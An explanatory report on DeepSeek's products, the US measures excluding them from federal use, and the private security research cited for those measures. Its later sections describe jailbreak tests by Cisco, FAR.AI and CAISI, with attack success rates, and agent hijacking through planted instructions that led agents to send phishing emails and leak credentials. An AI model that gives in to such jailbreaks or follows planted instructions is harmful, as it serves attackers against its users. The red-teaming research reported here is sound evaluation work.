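# Private security research on DeepSeek and its use in the case for excluding Chinese AI from US government procurement

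## DeepSeek's products and the US measures that exclude them

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. It makes large language models, programs that write text and computer code in response to a prompt. In 2025 several private security firms tested its products and published their findings, and from February of that year US lawmakers and officials drew up measures to keep the products out of government. Some of the measures cite the firms' findings, but the main argument for them concerns who makes the products and which state has power over the maker, and does not depend on the tests.

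Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 did about as well on standard tests as the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek charged far less for access and also let anyone download the model for free. Within a week, DeepSeek's phone app topped Apple's US chart of free apps. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

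*Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026) notes that DeepSeek released a successor to R1 in April 2026 and another in mid-October, a couple of days before news of the federal ban broke. The current line at the end of 2026 is V4, and TechNode reported in December that one version, V4.1 Flash, was already handling substantial live traffic on Huawei chips. The best-known private tests date from 2025 and were of R1 or the app as it was then, so they don't cover the products an agency would choose among today.

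### Three ways to use a DeepSeek model

Most people use DeepSeek through its hosted service, which consists of the company's own app, website and programming interface (which lets other software send requests). Prompts go to DeepSeek's servers in China, where a model computes the reply. DeepSeek receives whatever the user types or uploads, along with account details and information about the device.

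DeepSeek also publishes its main models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Anyone can download these open weights and run them on their own machines with freely available software. The weights cannot open a network connection by themselves, so prompts stay on those machines and DeepSeek cannot see them. A developer can choose to connect the model to tools that reach the internet, which is a risk with any model. The full-size models need a server with several expensive chips, so most individuals cannot run them.

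Many offices cannot run the model themselves, so other companies run the weights for them. Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 from their own clouds within two weeks of its release. With third-party hosting, prompts go to the hosting company and not to DeepSeek. The host's contract governs them, as does US law if the servers are in the United States.

Where users' data goes depends on who runs the model, but the model's behavior depends largely on its weights, which are the same on any server. If R1 writes careless code or answers dangerous requests, it will tend to do so on a server in Virginia as much as on one in Hangzhou, although a host can add filters. A flaw in DeepSeek's app or database affects only DeepSeek's own service. Much of the dispute over the US measures arises because people use evidence about the service to support rules about the model, or evidence about the model to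 support rules about the service.

The firms that tested DeepSeek all sell security products. Wiz sells cloud security, NowSecure tests mobile apps, Feroot monitors websites, and Cisco and CrowdStrike sell protection for corporate networks and, increasingly, for AI systems. An alarming result about the most talked-about app of the month is good advertising, so a firm has a reason to test DeepSeek rather than a less newsworthy product and to put the worst number in the headline. That doesn't make the number wrong, since other researchers can download R1 and repeat a test on it, and a firm that invented a flaw would risk the reputation its business depends on. The commercial interest is mainly a reason to check what, if anything, the firm compared DeepSeek with.

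### What Congress did in 2025

At first each agency decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek. The Department of Commerce was among those that did, according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026). In early February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would replace these separate decisions with one rule for the whole executive branch. The bill follows the pattern of the 2022 law that took TikTok off federal phones, and it makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security research.

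According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, S. 765, a Senate bill with the same aim, would give the White House budget office 60 days from enactment to write standards requiring agencies to remove the "covered application". The office would first have to consult the defence, intelligence, cybersecurity and procurement chiefs. The bill defines the "covered application" as the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service that High-Flyer or a company it owns develops or provides. This definition fits the hosted service well, but it fits R1 on an American company's server much less well, because High-Flyer provides no service there and a lawyer could dispute whether a file of weights is an "application".

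Other governments moved faster. By mid-February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek on state devices (Inside Global Tech, 2025), and Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had imposed their own limits.

In April 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that drew partly on the private findings. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, shaping answers to suit the party, and training its models on the outputs of American ones. The report's nonbinding recommendations were mostly about export controls on chips, but it also asked for action on the risks from Chinese AI models in general, which widened the target beyond DeepSeek's app.

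The committee's leaders, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, put that wider target into a bill in June 2025. Their No Adversarial AI Act would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that judges risky suppliers, list AI developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The budget office would publish and update the list, and agencies would have to exclude and remove the listed AI. An agency could make an exception for research, testing, counterterrorism or a mission-critical function if it notified the budget office and Congress in writing. A company could have its product taken off the list by proving that it did not come from an adversary. The bill does not make any of these decisions depend on a test of the product. Congress had not passed it by the time the annual defence act was finished that December, and the bill will lapse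 if it has not become law by 3 January 2027.

The defence act did contain a narrower ban, Section 1532, which the president signed into law in December 2025. It requires the Department of Defense to keep AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer off its systems and to remove any already there. Parts of the ban also cover other developers tied to the same four countries. The section also bars contractors from using such AI to carry out a defence contract. This matters because a contractor's programmers could use a DeepSeek model on their own machines without involving any government device. The secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as research and mission-critical work.

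Civilian agencies were not yet covered. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the later civilian order at length, reports that TechCrunch described a law from the same month as aimed at DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems.

### Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01

The Department of Homeland Security closed the gap without waiting for Congress by using the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, that act grew out of the department's 2017 directive against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. The act gave the government a standing procedure for such cases.

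Anyone, inside or outside government, can start the procedure by telling the Federal Acquisition Security Council that a supplier may be a danger. The council reviews public and non-public information and may then recommend exclusion, which stops new purchases, or removal, which takes out what agencies already have. The council cannot impose either. Inside Government Contracts (2025), a law firm's blog, explains that the recommendation goes to the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A company that the council names has 30 days to answer the recommendation and, if an order follows, 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. That court has already read the act broadly in a case about an American company, backing the Department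 of Defense's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

The first order under the act came in 2025, against the backup-software company Acronis AG, and covered only intelligence contracts and systems. It took effect on 11 July and was published on 18 September, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025).

The DeepSeek order also took effect before it was made public. Reports disagree about when it began. Johnson describes a letter from the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, ordering the exclusion on 26 June 2026. The signed order in the Federal Register gives 24 July as its "Original Release Date", and EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026), which compared the two dates, found nothing in the published text to explain the earlier one. 24 July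 is the better-supported date, and the Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) also takes it from the signed appendix. The department filed the notice on 19 October, and the Federal Register published it the next day.

The order requires agencies to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces for government buyers. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek products from their systems immediately or request an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or systems for specially restricted intelligence, as one would expect from how the 2018 act divides authority. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out that it does not cover private firms or individuals either.

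Removal extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", the broadest phrase in any of the measures now in force for civilian agencies. On an ordinary reading, it covers an American vendor's chatbot that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers and sends no prompts to China. It is harder to tell whether it covers products built on the smaller models DeepSeek released alongside R1, which are only partly DeepSeek's work because it made them by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), a machine-written audit and so better used as a lead than as an authority, reports that the order never defines "implementations" and never uses the word "weights". The Dispute Index notes that the order's scope is wider than its discussion of risk, which deals mostly with the service DeepSeek hosts.

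An agency can block an app by name, but it may not know which model powers a tool it bought from a contractor. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) called this a major tracking challenge.

An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing, show "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function or a national interest, and describe any other safeguards it proposes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, approves or refuses the request. Johnson reports that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, but Bot Mutiny quotes the order as saying "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". Counted from 24 July, that deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Agencies presumably had their copies in July, but a vendor who first heard of the ban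 in October was too late to ask a customer to apply.

The order encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic and tighten controls on outgoing data until removal is complete. The secretary must review the order within a year and every year after that. EconoTimes notes that the order neither estimates costs nor reports a confirmed breach.

### The provenance argument and Beijing's reply

Mullin's case for the order begins with the fact that DeepSeek is a private company in China and its servers are there. Chinese law, in the order's words, "permits extensive authority to government cyber and intelligence functions" to get into private companies' infrastructure. Supporters of exclusion usually mean the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Mullin concludes that when a civil servant pastes a document into the app,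 the prompt may carry sensitive data to China, where, alone or combined with public data, it "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs".

This is the provenance argument, and its supporters see it as a strength that it needs no proof of misconduct. Even if DeepSeek meant well and its app were secure, the Chinese state could still demand the data, and no software update could change that. The argument is strongest for the hosted service and much weaker when the weights run on American machines, because DeepSeek then holds no data to demand. To cover that case, its supporters must also claim that DeepSeek, or the state behind it, might have put something harmful into the model. The order makes this claim in one sentence, which states that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The private research it cites for security flaws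 is NowSecure's study of the iPhone app.

Johnson observes that some of Mullin's other concerns, about privacy and mass data collection, could apply to American models as well. In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models by harvesting their outputs on a huge scale. Bot Mutiny notes that the order does not cite the advisory. The order treats DeepSeek as a danger to government data and systems and does not accuse it of theft.

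At a press briefing on 20 October 2026, the news agency AFP asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the ban. The spokesperson Mao Ning said that China "consistently opposes overstretching the concept of national security", objected to the politicising of technology and trade, and said Beijing would protect the lawful rights of Chinese businesses. The Dispute Index notes that Mao speaks for the ministry, not for DeepSeek. Mao did not address the claim about Chinese law. The ministry had come closer to addressing it in February 2025, when another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to the first foreign bans by saying that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. An American official could accept that statement and still want the ban, because the concern is what Chinese law allows.

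## What Wiz, NowSecure and Feroot found in DeepSeek's database, app and website

Between 29 January and 6 February 2025, three security firms published findings about DeepSeek's hosted service. None tested the model itself. Wiz found a database of chat logs that anyone on the internet could open. Feroot found code on the login page that pointed to a state-owned phone company, and NowSecure found that the iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and stored passwords insecurely.

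### The open database

Wiz's researchers began as an outside attacker would, by looking for DeepSeek web addresses that were reachable from the internet. They found about 30, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot page and the documentation. They then tried less common ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections, and found two open. These led to a ClickHouse database, a kind that companies often use to store logs, which had no password. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look.

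The database had a web page where a visitor could run commands, and the researchers used it to list the tables. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January 2025. The entries included users' chats in plain text, secret keys for DeepSeek's systems and details of how those systems fit together. Each entry records a single event, so the table probably covered far fewer than a million conversations. Wiz did not say how many people were affected.

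Anyone who found the database had full control of it, which normally means being able to read, change or delete records. Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it. The researchers did not try this. They only listed what was there, then told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

It is not publicly known whether anyone else accessed the database before Wiz. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's technology chief, told Reuters that DeepSeek had closed it in less than an hour, but that it was so easy to find that others probably had found it too. His guess is reasonable because criminals constantly scan the internet for open databases, but it is not evidence of a theft. The oldest log entry is also of little help, because it shows when the logging began rather than when the database became reachable.

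### The iPhone app

NowSecure ran DeepSeek's app on real iPhones and recorded what it sent and stored. The finding that got the most attention concerned App Transport Security, a feature of the iPhone's operating system that by default stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections. Developers can switch it off for particular addresses or for the whole app, and DeepSeek had switched it off for the whole app. This exposes no data by itself, but it means the iPhone no longer blocks data sent unencrypted by mistake, and the app did send some data unencrypted.

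When a user first launched the app, it registered the phone over an unencrypted connection, exposing the phone's language setting, operating system and other details. A second unencrypted connection carried a longer profile of the device, parts of which the app had compressed and encrypted. Anyone positioned on the network between the phone and the server could read the unencrypted parts or alter them in transit. NowSecure accepts that no single item is very risky, but argues that the danger comes from combining many of them to identify a person.

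The app sent chats over an encrypted connection, unlike the device profile. In NowSecure's list of addresses that the app contacted, the ones for sending a prompt, loading the chat history and logging in all begin with "https", which means that the connection is encrypted. The two addresses used for the device profile begin with "http". This difference is easy to miss because the summary at the top of the report warns of "sensitive data" sent without encryption and lists prompts among the data at risk. The technology site BGR then reported that DeepSeek's mobile apps sent users' sensitive data to China with no encryption. A reader would naturally take that to include chats and the Android app, which NowSecure had not tested, but the published evidence does not show that chats or the Android app's data were sent unencrypted.

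The app also encrypted some data badly. It used Triple DES, a cipher based on a 1970s design that US government standards no longer allow for encrypting new data. The key was hard-coded, or written into the app itself, so anyone who took the app apart could find it and decrypt data from other people's phones. The app left out the initialization vector, a value that should change each time so that the same text does not always encrypt to the same result. The hard-coded key is the worst of these mistakes because even a stronger cipher would not protect data from someone who has the key.

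When NowSecure traced the encryption function as it ran, the data passing through it was a user ID that the app had generated. The function's name starts with "BDAutoTrack", a prefix from the analytics toolkit of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The outdated cipher therefore probably came with the toolkit, and other apps that use the toolkit may have the same flaw. Using an outdated cipher in a tracking component is sloppy, but much less serious than using one to protect people's conversations.

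The app's insecure data storage was a more serious problem for individual users. NowSecure recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a cache file on the phone. Apple's software saves server responses in this file unless the developer turns caching off, and DeepSeek apparently hadn't. An attacker would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone, so the flaw is a greater risk to someone who loses a phone than to a whole department.

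The app sent performance and tracking data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service. Some of that traffic went to an internet address in the United States registered to an American telecom company, but NowSecure warned that a server's location doesn't determine who can read the data on it. The app also exchanged data with Intercom, an American supplier of customer-service software. More importantly, South Korea's privacy commission found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had passed the text of users' prompts to Volcengine's operator without the users' consent. DeepSeek told the commission that it had stopped doing so on 10 April.

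Part of the result seems to hold for Android. *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025), a notice from the computing department at Canada's University of Waterloo, confirmed that the Android app also lacked transport security. The department expected the other weaknesses to apply to Android too, but it did not report testing for them or say which data the Android app sent unencrypted.

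NowSecure's findings describe the app as it stood in early February 2025, and it is not publicly known whether later versions fixed the flaws. NowSecure hoped that DeepSeek would fix them over time and advised organisations to test every new version of an app before allowing it.

### The login page

Feroot, a Canadian firm, examined the code that a browser downloads when someone logs in to DeepSeek's website. Part of the code was heavily obfuscated, or deliberately scrambled to make it hard to read. The deciphered code contained links to computers that China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, uses to check people's identities. Tau (2025), in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, reported the finding for the Associated Press on 5 February. In 2019, the US Federal Communications Commission had refused China Mobile permission to operate in the country, and in 2021 the Biden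 administration limited Americans' investments in it because of alleged military ties.

Before publishing, the news agency asked two academics to check the code. Serge Egelman of Berkeley and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary both confirmed the links to China Mobile, which makes Feroot's finding the best corroborated of the three. But nobody saw any data go to China Mobile. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, acknowledges in *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* that the firm's test logins in North America detected no transfer, and Reardon saw none either. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. Feroot and the academics examined the website but not the phone app.

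The code may have an ordinary purpose. Chinese phone companies sell a service that confirms a customer's phone number to a website, so the customer can log in without a password. A website that offered this would contain code for it, and the code would be inactive when someone with an American phone logged in. This explanation is a guess, because neither DeepSeek nor China Mobile answered the agency's questions.

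Tsarynny suspected something worse, telling Tau that "it's hard to believe that something like this was accidental" and speaking of Americans "unknowingly allowing China to survey" them. Somebody wrote the code for the link, so it was surely deliberate, but that doesn't establish its purpose. The other suspicious feature, code that records details of the user's device, is also weak evidence of the purpose, since Tau notes that technology companies everywhere collect such details for security, verification and advertising. The evidence supports a connection between DeepSeek's login system and China Mobile, but not the claim that China Mobile was receiving Americans' data.

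### How the findings reached the bill, the report and the order

Feroot's finding was the first used in the procurement argument. Gottheimer and LaHood cited the China Mobile link when they announced their bill to take DeepSeek off government devices on 6 February, the day after the Associated Press story. A device ban fits this evidence fairly well, since it would keep federal employees away from the login page. It would also have been a defensible precaution if the code turned out to be harmless, because DeepSeek had already disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China.

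The House select committee's April report went further. It cites press accounts of Feroot's finding, and it cites NowSecure on how much DeepSeek collects about its users. But it cites the BGR article, not the NowSecure study, for its claim that DeepSeek sends much of its data without meaningful protection. The study itself shows that the unencrypted connections carried device data. The report does not cite Wiz, which is odd because Wiz was the only one of the three firms to find users' chats exposed.

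On China Mobile, the committee concedes that the extent of any data transfer is unconfirmed, but in the next paragraph it asserts that DeepSeek's reliance on China Mobile's infrastructure "ensures" that Americans' data passes through networks the Chinese government controls. Only the concession fits what the researchers found. The committee concluded overall, in a passage CyberScoop quoted, that the website and app are "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". DeepSeek sends data to China, and the Chinese state may be able to demand it, but neither Feroot nor NowSecure had evidence of anyone gathering intelligence from it.

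A press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP then described DeepSeek's infrastructure as "linked to" ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile, though these links were quite different. NowSecure observed the app sending data to ByteDance's cloud, but the China Mobile link was only code that might send data.

By the time of the Homeland Security order in July 2026, NowSecure's study had become the main technical evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the order's footnotes cite it along with DeepSeek's privacy policy and the select committee's report, so the order seems to use Feroot's finding only secondhand. The order uses the present tense when it says the iPhone app "contains multiple critical vulnerabilities", although the study was more than 17 months old by then. A test that old can't establish what the current app contains, though it can still justify caution, especially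 when the developer hasn't shown that it fixed the problems.

The Stochastic Parrot found that the iPhone study is also the only research the order cites for its warning that DeepSeek's models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. The study fits that warning poorly, because NowSecure examined an app that sends prompts to a model on a remote server. It did not examine the model or report finding malware in the app. The government's own standards agency, NIST, had published two more relevant evaluations of DeepSeek's models, but neither appears in the footnotes.

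Some press coverage repeated the slip. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the worry about malware in the models and continues, "Indeed, open source security research has already found" critical flaws in the iPhone app. Those flaws are not evidence of malware in the models, because how well an app is built does not show whether the model behind it is dangerous.

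### Ordinary flaws, and a model that can run elsewhere

Critics of the order can point out that these failures are common among companies of any nationality. In 2023, Wiz found that a Microsoft AI team had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. Nobody proposed removing Microsoft from federal agencies over it. Wiz presented DeepSeek's database as an example of the basic mistakes companies make when they adopt AI in a hurry, and NowSecure calls DeepSeek "high profile, but not unique".

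I would add a problem of comparison, were the findings meant to show that DeepSeek is unusually careless.

None of the three firms ran its tests on a rival chatbot, so a buyer can't tell from their results whether DeepSeek's service was less secure than an American one in early 2025.

Supporters of exclusion can reply that the same flaw does more harm when the data concerns American officials and Beijing is likely to benefit. In 2024, the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into US internet providers. NowSecure notes that such access would let the hackers read or alter the app's unencrypted traffic. Device data can also help a spy decide whom to watch, even without the chat itself. In an example NowSecure admits is contrived, two people ask DeepSeek the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student, while the other is on a new iPad connected to FirstNet, the network for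 American emergency services, and so looks like a target for espionage.

What people type into the chatbot can be even more revealing, and it includes things they would never put in a video. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, told Tau that DeepSeek raises all the concerns TikTok does, with information likely to matter more to national security.

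This reply is persuasive about the stakes, but most of its force comes from Chinese jurisdiction rather than the flaws. If Beijing can order DeepSeek to hand over its data, it has little need to break into a database or intercept a phone's traffic. The flaws mainly add a risk from everyone else, such as criminals and other governments. The remedy is also different, because DeepSeek can fix flaws itself. It closed its database as soon as it heard from Wiz, and it could turn Apple's protection back on in an update. NowSecure also draws this distinction. It hoped for fixes to the security problems, but saw no easy way for American organisations to deal with the storage of their data in China.

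The harder objection to the order is that it also covers uses to which none of the three findings applies. R1's weights are open, so an agency can run the model on its own servers or through Microsoft, but the order forbids both without an exception. NowSecure, whose study the order cites against DeepSeek, recommended these same two options as ways to avoid the app's risks, though it warned that the model's built-in censorship would remain unless someone altered the model. The University of Waterloo gave its staff and students much the same advice.

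The order's wording partly reflects the difference. In the passage Woollacott quotes, the warning about collecting personal details and fingerprinting users applies to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models".

Supporters of a ban could still argue that a company this careless with a database may have been careless with its models. That is a fair reason to test the models, but a weak substitute for testing them, since configuring servers and training models are different jobs done by different people. A blanket ban is also simpler to explain to staff than a rule that permits R1 from one supplier and forbids it from another, which some employees would probably get wrong. But a blanket ban would also deny the model to agencies that would have used it safely.

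The select committee also wanted to counter what it described as a Chinese strategy of winning market share with cheap open models, which is partly why it recommended barring Chinese models, not just DeepSeek's app, from federal procurement. Someone who accepts that reason would want to exclude R1 from Microsoft's servers even if DeepSeek's app had no flaws.

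## How often DeepSeek's models gave in to jailbreaks in tests by Cisco and others

On 31 January 2025, two days after Wiz reported the open database, Cisco published a test of R1's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Cisco's researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, tried to jailbreak R1 on 50 harmful requests and succeeded every time. The 100% figure made headlines, but jailbreaks also succeeded 96% of the time in the same test against Meta's Llama, an American model that, like R1, anyone can download.

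### Cisco's 50 requests

Cisco picked its requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public set that researchers use to check what models will refuse. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, the categories range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violations. An automated program searched for a jailbreak for each request, and the attack success rate is the share of requests for which it found one. Software detected refusals, and people checked the apparent successes. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' wording to make the results repeatable. The assessment cost less than $50.

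The 50 items were harmful requests, and the program had to find a jailbreak for each, so the result doesn't mean that R1 answers any harmful request a person types in. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) wrongly described the items as common jailbreak prompts. Cisco counted whether the model complied, but did not report whether its answers were correct or would have helped a criminal.

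SecurityWeek lists the six models and reports the rate for o1. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports the rate for Claude, and HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* reports the rates for Gemini and Llama. The figure for GPT-4o comes from a reader's comment under Cisco's post.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Successes in 50 |
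| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

Fifty requests is a small sample. A model with a true rate of 94% would still give in to all 50 about one time in 22, so R1's true rate could plausibly be that low. The test cannot distinguish R1 from Llama, which resisted only two requests. If the two models were equally weak, chance alone would put both failed attacks on the same model about half the time. The test does distinguish both from o1, which gave in to 13 of 50 requests, a result that would be unlikely if its true rate were much above 40%. R1 is probably also weaker than GPT-4o. If those two were equally weak, chance would put all seven failed attacks on the same model only about once in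 80 tests.

Cisco wrote that R1's score "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". Llama resisted two requests. Several readers objected to Cisco's comparison in the comments, and CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* said R1 did not do much worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Techzine argued that the risk had nothing to do with Chinese servers and that organisations could run R1 themselves if they added their own safeguards.

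### Did cheap training weaken the safeguards?

Cisco suggested that the cheap methods used to train R1, reportedly for only about $6 million, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results; having the model check its own written reasoning; and distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, who told WIRED that the result "tells you that there's a trade-off".

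Cisco's test compared finished models from different companies, which differ in much more than the cost of training, so it did not show whether DeepSeek's cheap training methods made R1 easier to jailbreak. Testing this would require comparing versions of one model trained with and without those methods. Cisco did not report a score even for V3, the model DeepSeek turned into R1.

The scores Cisco did report fit the theory badly. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason in writing, and o1 gave in least often of the six models. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, and its model gave in almost as often as R1. Cisco's own post describes distillation as a way of making smaller models from the full-size one, which would happen too late to weaken R1 itself.

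A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little work into refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a study of safety reporting by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. Cisco's researchers later moved towards this view in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the differences between open models largely to their developers' priorities. Meta, for example, expects the companies that build on Llama to add their own protections. This explanation is also an inference, drawn partly from the developers' technical reports, but it accounts for Llama as well as R1. If it is right, DeepSeek could make its models harder to jailbreak without giving up its cheap training methods.

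### Later private tests

The threat-intelligence firm Kela jailbroke R1 days before Cisco did and called it "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. Kela said it had obtained several kinds of harmful output, including ransomware and instructions for making toxins, but the warning that Fortune quotes includes no success rate to compare with Cisco's.

The larger test by Chang and colleagues, from November 2025, covered eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V3.1. Each model received 1,024 single prompts and then faced longer conversations in which the attacker could keep trying. On single prompts, V3.1 gave in 18% of the time and Llama 3.3 17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the longer conversations, V3.1 gave in 80% of the time, which made it one of the weaker models but not the weakest. The American models fell on both sides of it,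 with Llama 3.3 at 87% and OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-20b, at 40%. The French model Mistral Large-2 gave in 93% of the time. A language model graded the answers, and Cisco warns that some grades may be wrong and that repeating the test could give different results.

Cisco reported an attack success rate of 100% against DeepSeek in January and 18% in November, but it used different attacks and requests in the second test and tested a different model. The drop doesn't mean that DeepSeek's models became five times safer. An attack success rate depends so heavily on the attack that it means little without other models' scores under the same conditions.

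In May 2026 Cisco turned to closed American models, which customers can use only through a company's service. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, gave 15 of them 2,006 single prompts each and made almost 7,000 further attempts in longer conversations. The success rates in conversation were:

- 88% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and 43% with it on
- 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro
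- 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4
- 11% to 16% for Anthropic's five Claude models
- 8% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the lowest of all

V3.1's 80% would fall between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but it suggests that the objection about Llama also applies to some closed models that American companies sell. The measures against DeepSeek do not stop an agency from buying Gemini 3 Pro or Grok.

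SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the findings are meant to inform Cisco's own AI security product, so Cisco gains when buyers distrust every model, not only DeepSeek's. Conley and Chang also suggest a procurement rule for suppliers from any country: require vendors to disclose jailbreak success rates for single prompts and for longer conversations, or else commission an independent test.

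The most recent detailed jailbreak test of a DeepSeek model comes from FAR.AI. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine sent V4-Pro requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's own API (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request, but under three attacks that needed little skill, it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in every field. Its answers under attack were almost as capable as usual.

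By then, DeepSeek's model, V4-Pro, had safeguards that worked against plain questions but were easy to get around. One of the three attacks was already public when DeepSeek's previous model was current, so DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a known weakness. Struppek and colleagues showed that V4-Pro is weak against these attacks, but they report no scores for American models, so it is unclear whether V4-Pro is unusually weak.

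### The government's own evaluation

The US government published a more direct comparison on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, and the rest covered areas such as security and censorship.

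When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap is far wider than the one Cisco found between R1 and Llama, partly because of which models CAISI chose. CAISI did not test Llama, and the only American open model it tested was gpt-oss, whose smaller version did fairly well in Cisco's tests. The result shows that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not show how they compare with American models in general.

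The way CAISI ran the models may also have affected the results. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' services. That could be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but not of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. A developer's service can include filters that the weights alone lack. In CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American models ran with such filters and the Chinese models ran without any. That setup fairly represents what an agency gets if it downloads a model and adds no filters of its own.

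CAISI also tested agents, which are models connected to tools such as email and files to carry out tasks. An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it will read, such as an incoming email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those built on leading American models. This ratio doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, since rates of 12% and 1% would produce it, and so would 60% and 5%. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

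CAISI carried out the evaluation after President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study Chinese models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has since published results that favour a Chinese developer. In its July 2026 study, none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. When CAISI tailored the attacks to each model, they succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, so the weakness it found in DeepSeek's agents is not common to all Chinese models.

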